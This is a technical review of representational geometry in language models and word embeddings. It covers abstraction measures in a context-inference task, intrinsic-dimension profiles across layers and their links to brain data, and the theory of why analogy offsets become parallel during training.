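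The two CCGP values for the stimulus stage differ because the 3/1 hold-out mixes up stimulus and context. The two held-out conditions share a stimulus in only four of its 16 splits. In the other 12, the training data link each held-out stimulus to the wrong context. If "baf" is held out in context 1 and "zir" in context 2, for example, the classifier has seen "baf" only in context 2 and "zir" only in context 1, so any reliance on the stimulus pushes both test conditions toward the wrong context. This may explain why context CCGP was 0.29, well below chance, in the lower layers of the original models, where the stimulus dominates. The test between stimuli avoids this confound and is the better measure of whether the context code can be reused, but the 3/1 hold-out matches the procedure used for the monkeys.

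The PS is much lower for context (0.495) than for stimulus identity (0.954), and both scores follow from a single interaction. For two stimuli and two contexts, the PS of either variable is (a² − g²)/(a² + g²), as in the four-word example, where a is the length of that variable's part and g is the length of the interaction. These scores make g about 0.15 times the length of the stimulus part and 0.58 times the length of the context part. If the parts are roughly perpendicular, the context part is therefore only about a quarter as long as the stimulus part, so the same interaction that barely affects the stimulus code greatly distorts the context code.

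The context code in these models resembles the distorted square of the four-word example, with a somewhat larger interaction. Some of that interaction is probably noise, because each condition's average comes from only 15 trials with different histories, so the true PS could be higher. Houghton and colleagues separated noise from interaction for nouns and verbs by splitting their data in half, but this analysis doesn't separate them. However, a few outsized coordinates may also have influenced the PS, because the researchers standardized each coordinate for their classifiers but not for the PS.

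### How similar the models and the hippocampus are

Zeng and Wang conclude that models that infer have a geometry like that of the human hippocampus. In both patients and models, the context code transfers better in those that infer. But the code did not transfer at all in patients who did not infer, whereas in models that did not infer, context had a CCGP of 0.884 before the stimulus, nearly as high as in models that did. A transferable context code is evidently not enough for inference.

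The prompt is a likely reason, because the model can reread every past trial in it, whereas a person has to remember them. By the middle of a block, the preceding lines show which rules apply, so the model can compute the context from them whether or not it would have reacted quickly to a switch. The geometry scores pool correct trials from the whole session, so they mostly describe the context code during stable periods. Measuring the geometry on the first trials after a switch would test inference more directly.

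For every completed trial, the prompt also gives the correct response and its reward, even when the model chose wrongly. The prompt therefore never shows that the model earned $0, and the model doesn't have to infer the right answer from a failure. It could find an earlier line identical to the latest one, look for the current stimulus in the surrounding lines and copy the response given there. This resembles the table of sequences that Bernardi and colleagues described, and it doesn't require a separate code for context. Zeng and Wang found that the models' attention to past trials shifted after a switch, and that sessions with larger shifts tended to have a more abstract context code, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.44. Either looking up past lines or updating a context code would produce this pattern.

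Model size could also explain the difference between sessions with and without inference. Larger models inferred more often, and their context offsets at baseline were more parallel. Zeng and Wang tested the difference by shuffling labels across sessions from all 11 models, so a difference between large and small models could be mistaken for one between inferring and not inferring. Comparing sessions within each model would remove this problem.

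The error analysis is better evidence because it compares trials within the same kind of session. In sessions with inference, context was less abstract on trials that models got wrong, especially by the PS, as in the patients and the monkeys. The context effect also remained when the researchers removed the coordinates that responded most strongly to context, response or outcome, so it does not depend on a few specialized coordinates.

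The open models in these results date from 2024. The proprietary models in the study date from 2025 and inferred more often, but only their developers can read their activations. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the low rate of inference in the open models is not a limit of language models in general.

### Training models on the task or on the geometry

Zeng and Wang trained the models in two ways to test whether the geometry matters for inference. Both used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices.

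The first method was ordinary next-token training on sequences from the task, using different made-up words from the test. The loss covered only the responses and outcomes, excluding the first trial after each switch, which was unpredictable. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 0.45 to 0.77. Although the loss did not include a geometry term, context's PS rose from 0.481 to 0.638 and its CCGP from 0.591 to 0.666 in the eight-condition analysis.

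The second method used only a geometric loss, GeoStruct, with no next-token prediction. The researchers averaged the activations at the stimulus for each of the eight conditions. They then computed the four offsets from context 1 to context 2, one for each combination of response and outcome, and computed the offsets for response and outcome in the same way. The loss falls as the cosines between the offsets for each variable approach 1. At its minimum, the eight averages would form a box with perfectly parallel edges.

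After this training, 43.2% of sessions showed inference, and accuracy on the first inference trial rose from 0.45 to 0.63. When the researchers applied the loss to the lower third of the layers, accuracy rose by 0.048, which was not significant. It rose by 0.166 when they applied the loss to the middle third and by 0.206 when they applied it to the upper third. With the loss on the upper layers, the PS for context in those layers reached about 0.87.

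This is the strongest evidence that the geometry helps to cause inference, because the loss never rewards the model for writing "left" or "right" correctly. But the loss does contain information about the answer, since the researchers computed the offsets from trials sorted by their true context, response and outcome. For the response offsets to be parallel, the activation at the stimulus must represent the correct response in the same direction in both contexts. That direction encodes the s·c interaction that the task requires, so the loss also trains the model to compute the answer. The model then only has to connect that direction to the output words.

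The result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a reusable context code. A loss on the context offsets alone would come closer, and the same loss with scrambled condition labels would show how much of the gain comes from parallel geometry in general. Ordinary training also produced a larger gain than the geometric loss, despite a lower PS in the upper layers, so a more parallel code does not necessarily mean more inference.

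### Measuring flexibility in a language model

Comparing the flexibility of language models and cortex would require an SD, which Zeng and Wang do not give. They plot decoding accuracy for each of the 35 dichotomies but don't report the average. Unlike Bernardi and colleagues, they also don't compare decoding accuracy with that of a factorized code with matching CCGP.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) computes the PS for pairs of concepts in language models and averages it over all the pairs. The PS can't replace the SD, though, because codes with a PS of 1 can have quite different SDs, as the clustered and square arrangements in the four-word example show.

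An SD for this task would also need the right baseline. The made-up words have unrelated codes, so the four stimuli sit roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron rather than a square. If the context only adds a fixed vector to each stimulus, a linear classifier can fully separate 16 of the 35 dichotomies and the SD can reach 0.92, which is above the 0.886 limit for the box built from context, response and outcome. An SD of 0.9 in a language model could therefore come from distinct words and a fixed context vector, without any interaction between stimulus and context.

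The same applies to the monkeys' values after the image appeared, since their neurons also encoded the images. But an additive code of image and context would not explain all of their data, because the action was abstract in all three areas and such a code would not make it so.

The dichotomies that can reveal an interaction are the ones the additive code classifies worst. For three of them, including the response, it gets at most six of the eight conditions right. A language model's answer is a linear readout of its last activation, so any model that answers correctly in all eight conditions must have the response's interaction by the last layer, whatever the SD of the earlier layers.

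The middle layers show signs of the same mixture. In sessions with inference, the response was easier to decode at the stimulus stage, but its offsets were less parallel. The context code was also less abstract at the stimulus stage than before the stimulus. When Zeng and Wang removed the directions that encode stimulus, response and outcome, the CCGP and PS for context partly recovered. Removing the same number of random directions did not have this effect. The activation therefore still contained the context code, along with the combination needed for the answer.

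A network can carry such an interaction and still have probes that transfer. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies this in a small network that computes the logical AND of pairs of inputs. It addresses Marks's 2024 observation that the XOR of two features can often be read linearly from a model's activations. This seems to threaten transfer, because a probe for one feature, trained only where the other is absent, could learn the XOR instead, just as the XOR classifier trained on English words became a gender probe.

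In the small network, both the XOR and the plain feature can be read out, but the weight vector for the XOR is about 2.4 times as long. Training normally penalizes large weights, so it favours the plain feature, and the probe transfers. In the four-word example, a weight vector 2.4 times as long would correspond to a g of about 0.42, at which a transferred probe is still more than 91% accurate. For the reversal task, one could compare the weights that read out the context with those that read out the response, at each layer of a model that infers.

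## The number of dimensions used from layer to layer

Researchers have also measured the intrinsic dimension of language model activations, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of activations locally. In many models it peaks in the middle layers, where grammar and meaning become easy to decode, and some researchers call these layers an abstraction phase. This use of "abstraction" seems to conflict with the one in neuroscience, where an abstract code has one reusable direction per variable and therefore few dimensions.

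### Estimating dimension from nearest neighbours

The usual estimators rely on volume growing faster with distance when there are more dimensions. Doubling the radius multiplies a disc's area by 4 and a 50-dimensional ball's volume by 2⁵⁰. Nearly all of that ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a point's nearest neighbours are all almost the same distance away.

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) turns this into an estimator called TwoNN, which needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the density of points is constant nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second-nearest. The probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds some value μ is then the share of the ball's volume that lies within r₂/μ of the centre, which is μ⁻ᵈ in d dimensions.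 It follows that log(r₂/r₁) averages 1/d, so for N points

d = N / Σ log(r₂/r₁)

When the second neighbour is on average about 2% farther away than the first, the mean log ratio is 0.02, which gives a dimension of 50. For points along a line, the mean log ratio would be 1.

With 10,000 points, the random error in d is about 1%, and the choice of scale matters more. A line drawn with a thick pen is two-dimensional at distances smaller than its width and one-dimensional at larger distances. Similarly, noise can raise an estimate that uses only the closest neighbours. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) introduced GRIDE to address this by comparing neighbours farther out, typically the k-th and the 2k-th. With k = 1, GRIDE is the same as TwoNN. Researchers compute it for several values of k and look for a range where the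 estimate hardly changes.

The drawback of larger scales is that the density is less likely to be constant over a wider region, as *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) points out. The differences in distance are also tiny. In 50 dimensions, the 64th neighbour is on average about 1.4% farther away than the 32nd.

Counting principal components, as Shai and colleagues did for their small transformers, gives a linear dimension instead. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, illustrate the difference between intrinsic and linear dimension with a ring. A single angle locates any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 1, but a flat ring spans two linear dimensions and a warped ring spans more. The circle of weekdays in Mistral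 7B is nearly flat.

### The peak in the middle layers

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) found that the dimension rises and then falls across the layers of transformers trained on proteins and images. The paper averaged the activations over each sequence and estimated the intrinsic dimension at every layer with TwoNN. In three protein models, the dimension rose to peaks of about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the network, with higher peaks in larger models. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 and stayed there for more than half of the layers, whatever the model's width, before rising again near the output. In the image models, the dimension peaked at 25 to 32 and then fell to about 22.

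The low-dimensional layers after the peak carried the most semantic information. Valeriani and colleagues checked whether an image's nearest neighbours belonged to the same class, and whether a protein's nearest neighbours were its distant evolutionary relatives. Both kinds of agreement were highest in these layers.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studied five language models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B, OLMo 7B and OPT 6.7B. Each has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The researchers drew 50,000 20-word passages, counting punctuation marks as words, from each of three corpora (novels, Wikipedia and a mixed collection), and divided them into groups of 10,000. They applied GRIDE to the activations at the last token, usually with k around 32. Halving or doubling k hardly changed the profiles.

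The dimension was in the tens in every model. It peaked between about layers 6 and 20, except in OPT, where it peaked between layers 17 and 23. A smaller peak often followed near the output. Shuffling the words of each corpus kept the dimension low in every layer. Shuffled text has the same word frequencies and more varied word order, so varied wording alone can't explain the peak. In Pythia, the peak grew during training.

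Cheng and colleagues link the peak to three changes in what the activations contain. The first is a shift from information about the text's surface to information about its structure. In the early layers, a probe could recover a sentence's length and which words it contained, but its accuracy fell around the start of the peak. Probes for whether two adjacent words had been swapped, whether one word had been replaced by a random one, and whether two clauses were in a plausible order were most accurate in or near the peak.

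Linear classifiers for two other tasks, film review sentiment and toxic comment detection, also first reached their final accuracy at the peak layers and kept it in later layers.

The third change is that different models' representations are more similar at the peak. For each text, the researchers took its nearest neighbour in one model and checked how high that neighbour ranked in another model. The ranks were highest where the peaks of the two models overlapped. The peak layers of Pythia and OPT, the models with the highest dimensions, predicted neighbours in the other models better than the other models predicted theirs.

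Models with earlier peaks also predicted text better. Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, the layer where the peak starts had a rank correlation of 0.65 with surprisal, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the actual next token. The evidence for a link between peak height and surprisal was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). But the 15 combinations include only five models, and much of the correlation with starting layer could come from OPT, which is the oldest model and has the latest-starting peak.

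Valeriani and colleagues found the most semantic information in the layers after the peak in dimension, and Cheng and colleagues found it in the layers within the peak. Part of the disagreement probably comes from their different tests. A nearest-neighbour test succeeds only if the property has a large effect on distances, while a linear probe needs only a direction that separates the classes. If sentiment were one of 50 independent variables that contributed equally to the activations, it would account for 2% of the squared distance between two reviews on average. A review's nearest neighbours would then be a poor guide to its sentiment, but a linear probe could still detect it.

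### Later tests of the profile

The middle peak also appears in newer models. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports the same hunchback shape in many open-weight models. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the TwoNN estimate peaked at 19 to 22 dimensions in six models, although the length of their activation vectors ranged from 768 to 2,048.

*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the peak in six models, three of them new to this research, and then compared sentences that differ in one aspect of grammar. One set contained sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting". The other replaced "and" with "that", which nests the later clause inside the earlier one. The two sets had the same dimension in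 the early layers, but the nested sentences had a higher dimension from around the peak onwards.

Other kinds of difficulty affected the dimension differently across layers. Sentences like "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" are harder for people than sentences like "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", and they had a higher dimension only in the layers up to the peak.

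Baroni and colleagues tested whether the peak layers matter by removing one layer at a time and checking whether the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, removing a layer within the peak changed the predictions especially often for the sentences with "and" or "that". The other contrasts did not show this effect, so the peak is linked more to nested clauses than to difficult sentences in general.

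### Sentences with a known number of free parts

Like Shai and colleagues' data, the generated English sentences in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) have a known number of variables. Each 17-word sentence followed a template with 12 slots, such as a job, a colour and an animal, and each slot had 50 possible words. In one dataset, the researchers chose all 12 words independently. In the others, they tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, which left 6, 4 or 3 independent choices. Individual words were equally frequent in all four datasets.

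The intrinsic dimension rose with the number of independent choices at every layer of the trained models. Going from 3 to 12 choices added about 25 dimensions in Pythia models of several sizes, or nearly three per additional choice. This is plausible because 50 words can differ from one another in more than one way.

Across Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens, while the number of principal components needed for 99% of the variance grew in proportion to the width of the activations. A small amount of variance spread over many directions is enough to produce that growth. For example, if 20 directions hold 95% of the variance and the remaining 5% is spread evenly across all the others, reaching 99% takes 80% of those others, which is about 390 directions at width 512 and 3,260 at width 4,096.

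Shuffling the words within each sentence also lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear dimension. In seven of the nine models, the linear dimension correlated with how well a file-compression program could shrink the dataset (rank correlations of 0.86 to 1), while the intrinsic dimension did not. Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear dimension reflects the form of the text and the intrinsic dimension its meaning. However, the shuffled sentences look unlike anything in the training data, so the drop in intrinsic dimension could partly reflect how models process unfamiliar input.

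The changes during training give some support to the interpretation based on meaning. In an untrained Pythia, the dimension increased with the number of independent choices for both shuffled and unshuffled sentences. By the end of training, this relationship was much weaker for shuffled sentences but still strong for unshuffled ones. The change came at about step 1,000 of 143,000. Just before then, the intrinsic dimension fell sharply, and afterward it changed by different amounts in different layers. The models' scores on language and reasoning benchmarks began to rise at about the same time. A similar transition appeared in the linear count and on shuffled text, so it seems to be a general reorganization of the activations that coincides with new abilities, rather than a specific sign that the models understand sentences.

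### Brain recordings

Researchers who predict brain activity from language models have long found that the middle layers work best. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) compares this pattern with the number of dimensions each layer uses. Three people listened to about 20 hours of podcasts in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow. The study fitted linear maps to predict the response of each small region of the brain from each layer's activations. In four models, the correlation across layers between GRIDE's estimate of dimension and prediction accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.96. The number of principal components correlated with accuracy about as strongly.

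Any two quantities that rise and then fall with depth will correlate in this way. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) offers better evidence of a link. During the training of Pythia 6.9B, the layer with the highest dimension moved around before settling at layer 13, which also best predicted the scanner data. A fixed effect of depth would not explain that. The pattern also appeared in recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. Training a speech model to predict brain scans increased both its dimension and the amount of meaning that probes could read from it.

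High dimension alone does not make features good at predicting brain activity. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello also gave every word a random vector and transformed it into features with an adjustable dimension. Even when these features had a higher dimension than the best language model layers, their predictions correlated with brain activity at only about 0.04, compared with more than 0.1 for those layers. The researchers conclude that a high dimension is a symptom of learning many useful features. The best layer for some parts of the brain may also fall slightly outside the high-dimensional phase. For descriptions of images, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) found that predictions of brain activity were best just after that phase.

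### What the estimates depend on

The estimated dimension of a cloud of activations depends heavily on which texts are in it. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B's activations on 10,000 passages ending in nouns with those on 10,000 ending in prepositions. Nouns had the higher dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each class, each used 400 times, prepositions had the higher dimension.

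Activations of the same word in different contexts usually lie close together. If a word occurs more often in the sample than the number of neighbours the estimator uses, all the neighbours of a point tend to be the same word, and the estimate describes how that word varies with context. If it occurs less often, some neighbours must be different words, and the estimate also reflects how words are arranged relative to one another. Osman and colleagues calculate that, in a sample of N texts, the switch from the first case to the second begins when the number of different final words reaches N/k, where k is now the rank of the farther of the two neighbours. For 10,000 texts and k = 128, that is about 78 words. The switch occurred where they predicted in all eight models they tested.

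The middle peak appeared on both sides of the switch, which suggests it is a real feature of the models. At the switch, a sharp extra peak appeared near the output. Activations of the same word cluster less tightly there, and other words enter the neighbourhood. The researchers consider this extra peak an artefact. The same effect may account for some of the late peaks in other studies, since ordinary text mixes very common final words with rare ones.

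Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, make the more basic objection that the estimators don't measure the true intrinsic dimension. They prove that the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next, yet the estimates do rise. The proof relies on most steps in a neural network being Lipschitz, which means that they can't stretch any distance by more than a fixed factor. Such a step can crumple a two-dimensional sheet but can't make it three-dimensional. They add that for language models the true dimension is always zero, because texts made from a finite set of tokens can produce only separate points. The estimators also underestimate the true dimension more as it grows, so the height of a peak is unreliable.

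The proof doesn't fully apply to the language model profiles, which describe only the last token. That token's activation depends on the previous layer's activations at all earlier positions, so the cloud of last-token activations can gain dimensions as attention brings in the rest of the text. The argument about separate points does apply, but it concerns distances far smaller than those between sampled texts. Similarly, a tightly crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional up close but fills space much like a solid at the scale of the whole ball. It is safer to treat the estimates as an effective dimension at the scale of the sample.

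Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the profile mostly reflects how widely the variance is spread over linear directions. They measured this spread with an entropy that is high when many directions have similar variance. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the entropy rose and fell across the layers much as the GRIDE estimates did. The spread can't be the whole explanation, because shuffling the words in Lee and colleagues' sentences raised the number of linear dimensions but lowered the intrinsic dimension.

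### Two meanings of abstraction

Cheng and colleagues use "abstraction" to mean information about grammar and meaning rather than surface form. For Bernardi and colleagues, abstraction requires classifiers to transfer to unseen conditions. Activations can be abstract in both senses, but the number of dimensions alone doesn't show whether they are.

A factorized code has few dimensions only relative to the number of combinations it represents. For the eight conditions in the monkeys' task, it needs three dimensions instead of seven. Thousands of unrelated texts differ in topic, tense, tone and many other variables. If a model gave each of 50 such variables its own direction, the activations would span 50 dimensions, and the offsets for each variable would still be perfectly parallel. A layer that starts to represent more properties of the text will therefore have a higher dimension, even if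 it represents them all separately.

Intrinsic dimension is not a substitute for SD either. SD depends on how a few chosen conditions are placed relative to one another, while intrinsic dimension depends on everything that varies in a sample. Here are three idealized clouds, each with eight conditions picked out from it and with very little scatter around each condition:

| Cloud | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimension | PS | SD |
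|---|---|---|---|---|
| One curve through eight equally distant points | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Three variables, each along its own direction | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.886 |
| Fifty variables, each along its own direction | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.886 |

In the last two rows, the conditions combine two values of each of three variables, so their averages form a box. In the cloud with the lowest intrinsic dimension, a linear classifier can separate every grouping of the conditions, because the cloud follows a curve that winds through seven linear dimensions. The cloud with the highest intrinsic dimension has no interactions between variables. Its 47 variables that don't define the conditions add dimensions without changing the PS or the SD.

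SD is closer to a measure of linear dimension than of intrinsic dimension. Jazayeri and Ostojic suggest that intrinsic dimension reflects which variables a population of neurons encodes, while linear dimension reflects how the population arranges them for later processing. Linear dimension is therefore relevant to the trade-off between flexible readout and generalization that the distorted square balances.

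In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured both intrinsic dimension and transfer, mainly in Qwen3 models. They trained a probe to recognize patterns such as ABBA in sequences like "cat dog dog cat", then tested it on sequences with entirely different words, such as "oil pig pig oil". As with CCGP, the probe could succeed only if the code for the pattern did not depend on the words. It transferred best in the middle layers, where the identity of the words was harder to read. In contrast to the profile above, the intrinsic dimension was lower in these layers.

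The profile probably differs because of the kind of text, since Osman and colleagues found the usual middle peak in Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues measured the dimension on the steps of the model's answers to school maths problems. Consecutive steps share nearly all of their text, so a point's nearest neighbours may often come from the same answer. In that case, the estimate may describe how the activation changes as the model writes one solution. The probes used the pattern sequences instead, so the study doesn't show how many dimensions the activations had when the patterns transferred. Measuring the dimension, PS and SD on the same activations would show whether the offsets are most parallel in the layers with the most dimensions.

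## How parallel directions form during training

The training objectives of word2vec and language models do not reward parallel offsets, so any parallelism must come from the statistics of the text and how training fits them. For word embeddings, researchers can derive much of it from counts of which words occur together.

### From probability ratios to vector differences

Let P(i) be the frequency of word i, and P(i, j) the probability that words i and j occur within a few words of each other. If words fell at random, P(i, j) would equal P(i)·P(j). Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures the departure from this:

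PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j))]

In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that, given enough dimensions, word2vec's loss is lowest when the dot product of a word's vector and a neighbour's vector equals their PMI, up to a constant. For any neighbour x, it follows that

(king − queen)·x = PMI(king, x) − PMI(queen, x) = log [P(x near king) / P(x near queen)]

The frequency of x appears in both PMIs and cancels, and the logarithm turns the remaining ratio of probabilities into a difference of vectors. The same equation holds for the offset between "man" and "woman", so the two offsets are equal if the ratios agree for every x. For example, if "he" is 20 times as common near "king" as near "queen", it must also be 20 times as common near "man" as near "woman". The ratios for "crown", "football" and every other word must match in the same way, though each word can have a different ratio.

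The log probability of each neighbouring word must be the sum of a gender part and a royalty part, with no interaction between them. Trager and colleagues found the same condition for a language model's next-word scores.

In *Analogies Explained* (2019), Allen and Hospedales express the condition in terms of paraphrase. The sum of the vectors for "king" and "woman" represents the neighbours expected near both words. This holds exactly only if the two words occur independently of each other, both overall and near any given neighbour. Under these conditions, the vectors for the four words form a parallelogram if "king" and "woman" together predict the same neighbours as "man" and "queen" together. Real words violate these conditions to some extent, and Allen and Hospedales derive an error term for each violation.

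Earlier proofs needed stronger assumptions. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) criticizes one for assuming that all words are equally frequent and another for assuming that word vectors point evenly in all directions. Its theorem drops both assumptions but requires the vectors to reproduce the co-occurrence statistics exactly, which vectors with a few hundred dimensions cannot do for a large vocabulary.

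Offsets can also be parallel without being equal. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, Lee and Verma, 2023) studies a simple method that pulls the vectors of neighbouring words together and pushes others apart. At its optimum, the difference between two words' vectors depends on how much more often each word x occurs near one than near the other. If these differences in co-occurrence for one pair are ζ times those for another, with the same ζ for every x, the offsets are parallel and their lengths differ by a factor of ζ. The four words form a parallelogram when ζ is 1 and a trapezoid otherwise. A parallelism score (PS) would be 1 in both cases, but 3CosAdd can miss the right answer in a trapezoid.

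Ri and colleagues checked this condition on Wikipedia counts for the word pairs in BATS. The differences in counts were much closer to proportional for true analogies than for shuffled ones. But the highest cosine, 1.000, was for "fall : rise = under : over", which is not a good example of an analogy. A few very common neighbours such as "the" could dominate these cosines, because they have the largest differences in raw probability.

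### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, ask why real text comes close to these conditions, and which analogies an embedding should learn first. They work with the table of ratios M(i, j) = P(i, j)/(P(i)·P(j)), whose logarithm is the PMI. Like any symmetric table, M is a sum of simple patterns:

M(i, j) = λ₁·v₁(i)·v₁(j) + λ₂·v₂(i)·v₂(j) + …

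Each v is an eigenvector, which assigns one number to every word, and its eigenvalue λ measures how much of the table that eigenvector explains. An embedding with K dimensions keeps the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and uses √λ₁·v₁(i), √λ₂·v₂(i) and so on as the coordinates of word i.

In their model, a word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and each attribute changes the co-occurrence ratio by its own factor. In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + p when two words share the attribute's value and 1 − p when they differ, where p is the attribute's strength. For the four-word example, with gender s of strength p and language c of strength q, the ratio for two words is

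M = (1 + p·ss′)(1 + q·cc′) = 1 + p·ss′ + q·cc′ + pq·(sc)(s′c′)

The coordinates of a word are therefore 1, √p·s, √q·c and √(pq)·sc. Apart from the constant, this is the rule from the four-word example, and the interaction term is the product of the two factor terms. The cosine between the gender offsets is (1 − q)/(1 + q), which is 0.6 when q is 0.25.

Taking the logarithm of M turns the product into a sum, so the interaction disappears and the offsets are exactly parallel whatever the strengths. This explains why analogies work better when the embedding comes from the PMI than when it comes from M. On Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the logarithm gave higher accuracy on the Google test, and accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions increased.

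The model also explains why analogies work with only a few dimensions. The interaction between two attributes of strengths p and q has an eigenvalue proportional to pq, which is smaller than p and q, so the separate attributes come first. But if strengths differ widely, the interaction between two strong attributes can come before a weak attribute. With strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the strongest interaction has a weight of 0.72, so it comes before the weakest attribute. An embedding made from M then loses its parallelograms as it gains dimensions.

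Word embeddings can form analogies even without text in which the paired words occur together. In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos deleted such text and found that "king" − "queen" + "woman" still gives "man". Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for each relation's pairs to zero in a table of Wikipedia co-occurrences and found very little loss of accuracy. In a model with eight attributes and 256 words, only 256 of the 65,536 entries link words that differ in gender alone. The other entries still reflect which words tend to occur near feminine words, and that is enough to determine the position of "queen".

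The structure is also robust to noise and missing words. Analogies remained accurate when the researchers multiplied every entry in the table by random noise. In a version with 12 attributes, they also remained accurate when only 15% of the 4,096 possible words existed, which removes more than 97% of the table. In the noisy versions, using too many dimensions reduces accuracy because the extra ones mostly fit the noise.

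The model assumes that each attribute acts independently of the others, which an exact parallelogram requires. It is therefore better evidence about the order in which analogies appear, and how robust they are, than about why language has this property. It also leaves out words with several meanings and attributes that form hierarchies. The independence assumption suits singular-plural pairs, which differ in little but number, better than relations such as that between fox and den.

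### Directions learned one at a time

Factorizing the PMI table directly is a bad way to imitate word2vec. The PMI of two words that never occur together is minus infinity, and rare pairs have extreme values, so a least-squares fit spends most of its dimensions on them. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, approximate word2vec's loss instead. With a suitable weighting of word pairs, the approximate loss is lowest when the vectors reproduce the top patterns of a different table:

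T(i, j) = 2·(M(i, j) − 1) / (M(i, j) + 1)

T is close to the PMI when M is near 1. For M = 3, T is 1 and the PMI is 1.10. But T can't go below −2, its value when two words never occur together. The vectors compared below all had 200 dimensions and were built from 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

| Method | Accuracy on the Google test |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training on the approximate loss | 65.1% |
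| Factorizing T directly | 66.3% |
| Factorizing the PMI, with negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Factorizing the PMI | 8.4% |

The exact argument about probability ratios guarantees little once the number of dimensions is limited, as the 8.4% figure shows. Korchinski and colleagues avoid the problem by adding 0.01 to M before taking the logarithm.

The approximate loss also has an exact solution for the whole course of training. If the vectors start out small, each pattern grows independently along an S-shaped curve, and pattern k appears after a time of about

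τ = (1/λ)·ln(λ / starting size)

where λ is its eigenvalue. With a starting size of 0.001, a pattern with λ = 10 appears at time 0.9 and one with λ = 1 at time 6.9. The embedding therefore gains one dimension at a time, and stopping early has the same effect as choosing a smaller embedding. The first three patterns on Wikipedia correspond to biography, government and geography.

Karkada and colleagues then examine how offsets develop, using about 30 word pairs with the same relation, such as "went" and "going". They compute a table of dot products between all the offsets. The eigenvalues of this table fit a standard random model, in which each offset is a shared vector plus noise. The largest eigenvalue is far above the rest and corresponds to the average offset. Their signal-to-noise ratio is this eigenvalue divided by the mean eigenvalue. For 30 offsets of equal length with a cosine of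 0.3 between any two, the ratio is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7.

The ratio rises and then falls as the embedding gains dimensions. The shared part of an offset lies mostly in a few of the top patterns, so later dimensions add noise. Analogy accuracy often stays high even as the offsets become less parallel, because words move apart in a larger space and fewer wrong answers lie near the right one.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this analysis to models that predict the next token. Concepts again emerge as principal components of the training statistics. A model learns them one after another with a plain square loss, but all at once with a reweighted square loss.

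### The cosine as a quantity that changes

Yang and colleagues derive the cosine between offsets at every moment of training. Their network has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and predicts a target vector for each example. The examples have two binary properties, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue).

Both the inputs and the targets have a shape component, a colour component and an interaction component. Let ν be the squared size of the interaction component divided by the squared size of the shape component. The cosine between the two shape offsets is then (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), as in the four-word example.

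Each component grows in the hidden layer according to its own equation:

dλ/dt = 2γ·λ·x·y / (1 + γλ)²

where λ is the component's squared size in the hidden layer, x and y are its squared sizes in the inputs and targets, and γ is a constant that reflects how weakly training penalizes large output weights. Early on, λ is small and grows exponentially at a rate proportional to x·y. Later, the denominator takes over, and λ grows only like the square root of x·y·t. The ratio of the interaction to the shape component therefore settles at √(ν_x·ν_y), where ν_x is the ratio in the inputs and ν_y the ratio in the targets. The final cosine is

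(1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y))

For ν_x = 0.5 and ν_y = 0.08, the square root of the product is 0.2, so the hidden layer's final cosine is 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. This is between the cosines of the inputs (0.33) and the targets (0.85). The final cosine is 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction.

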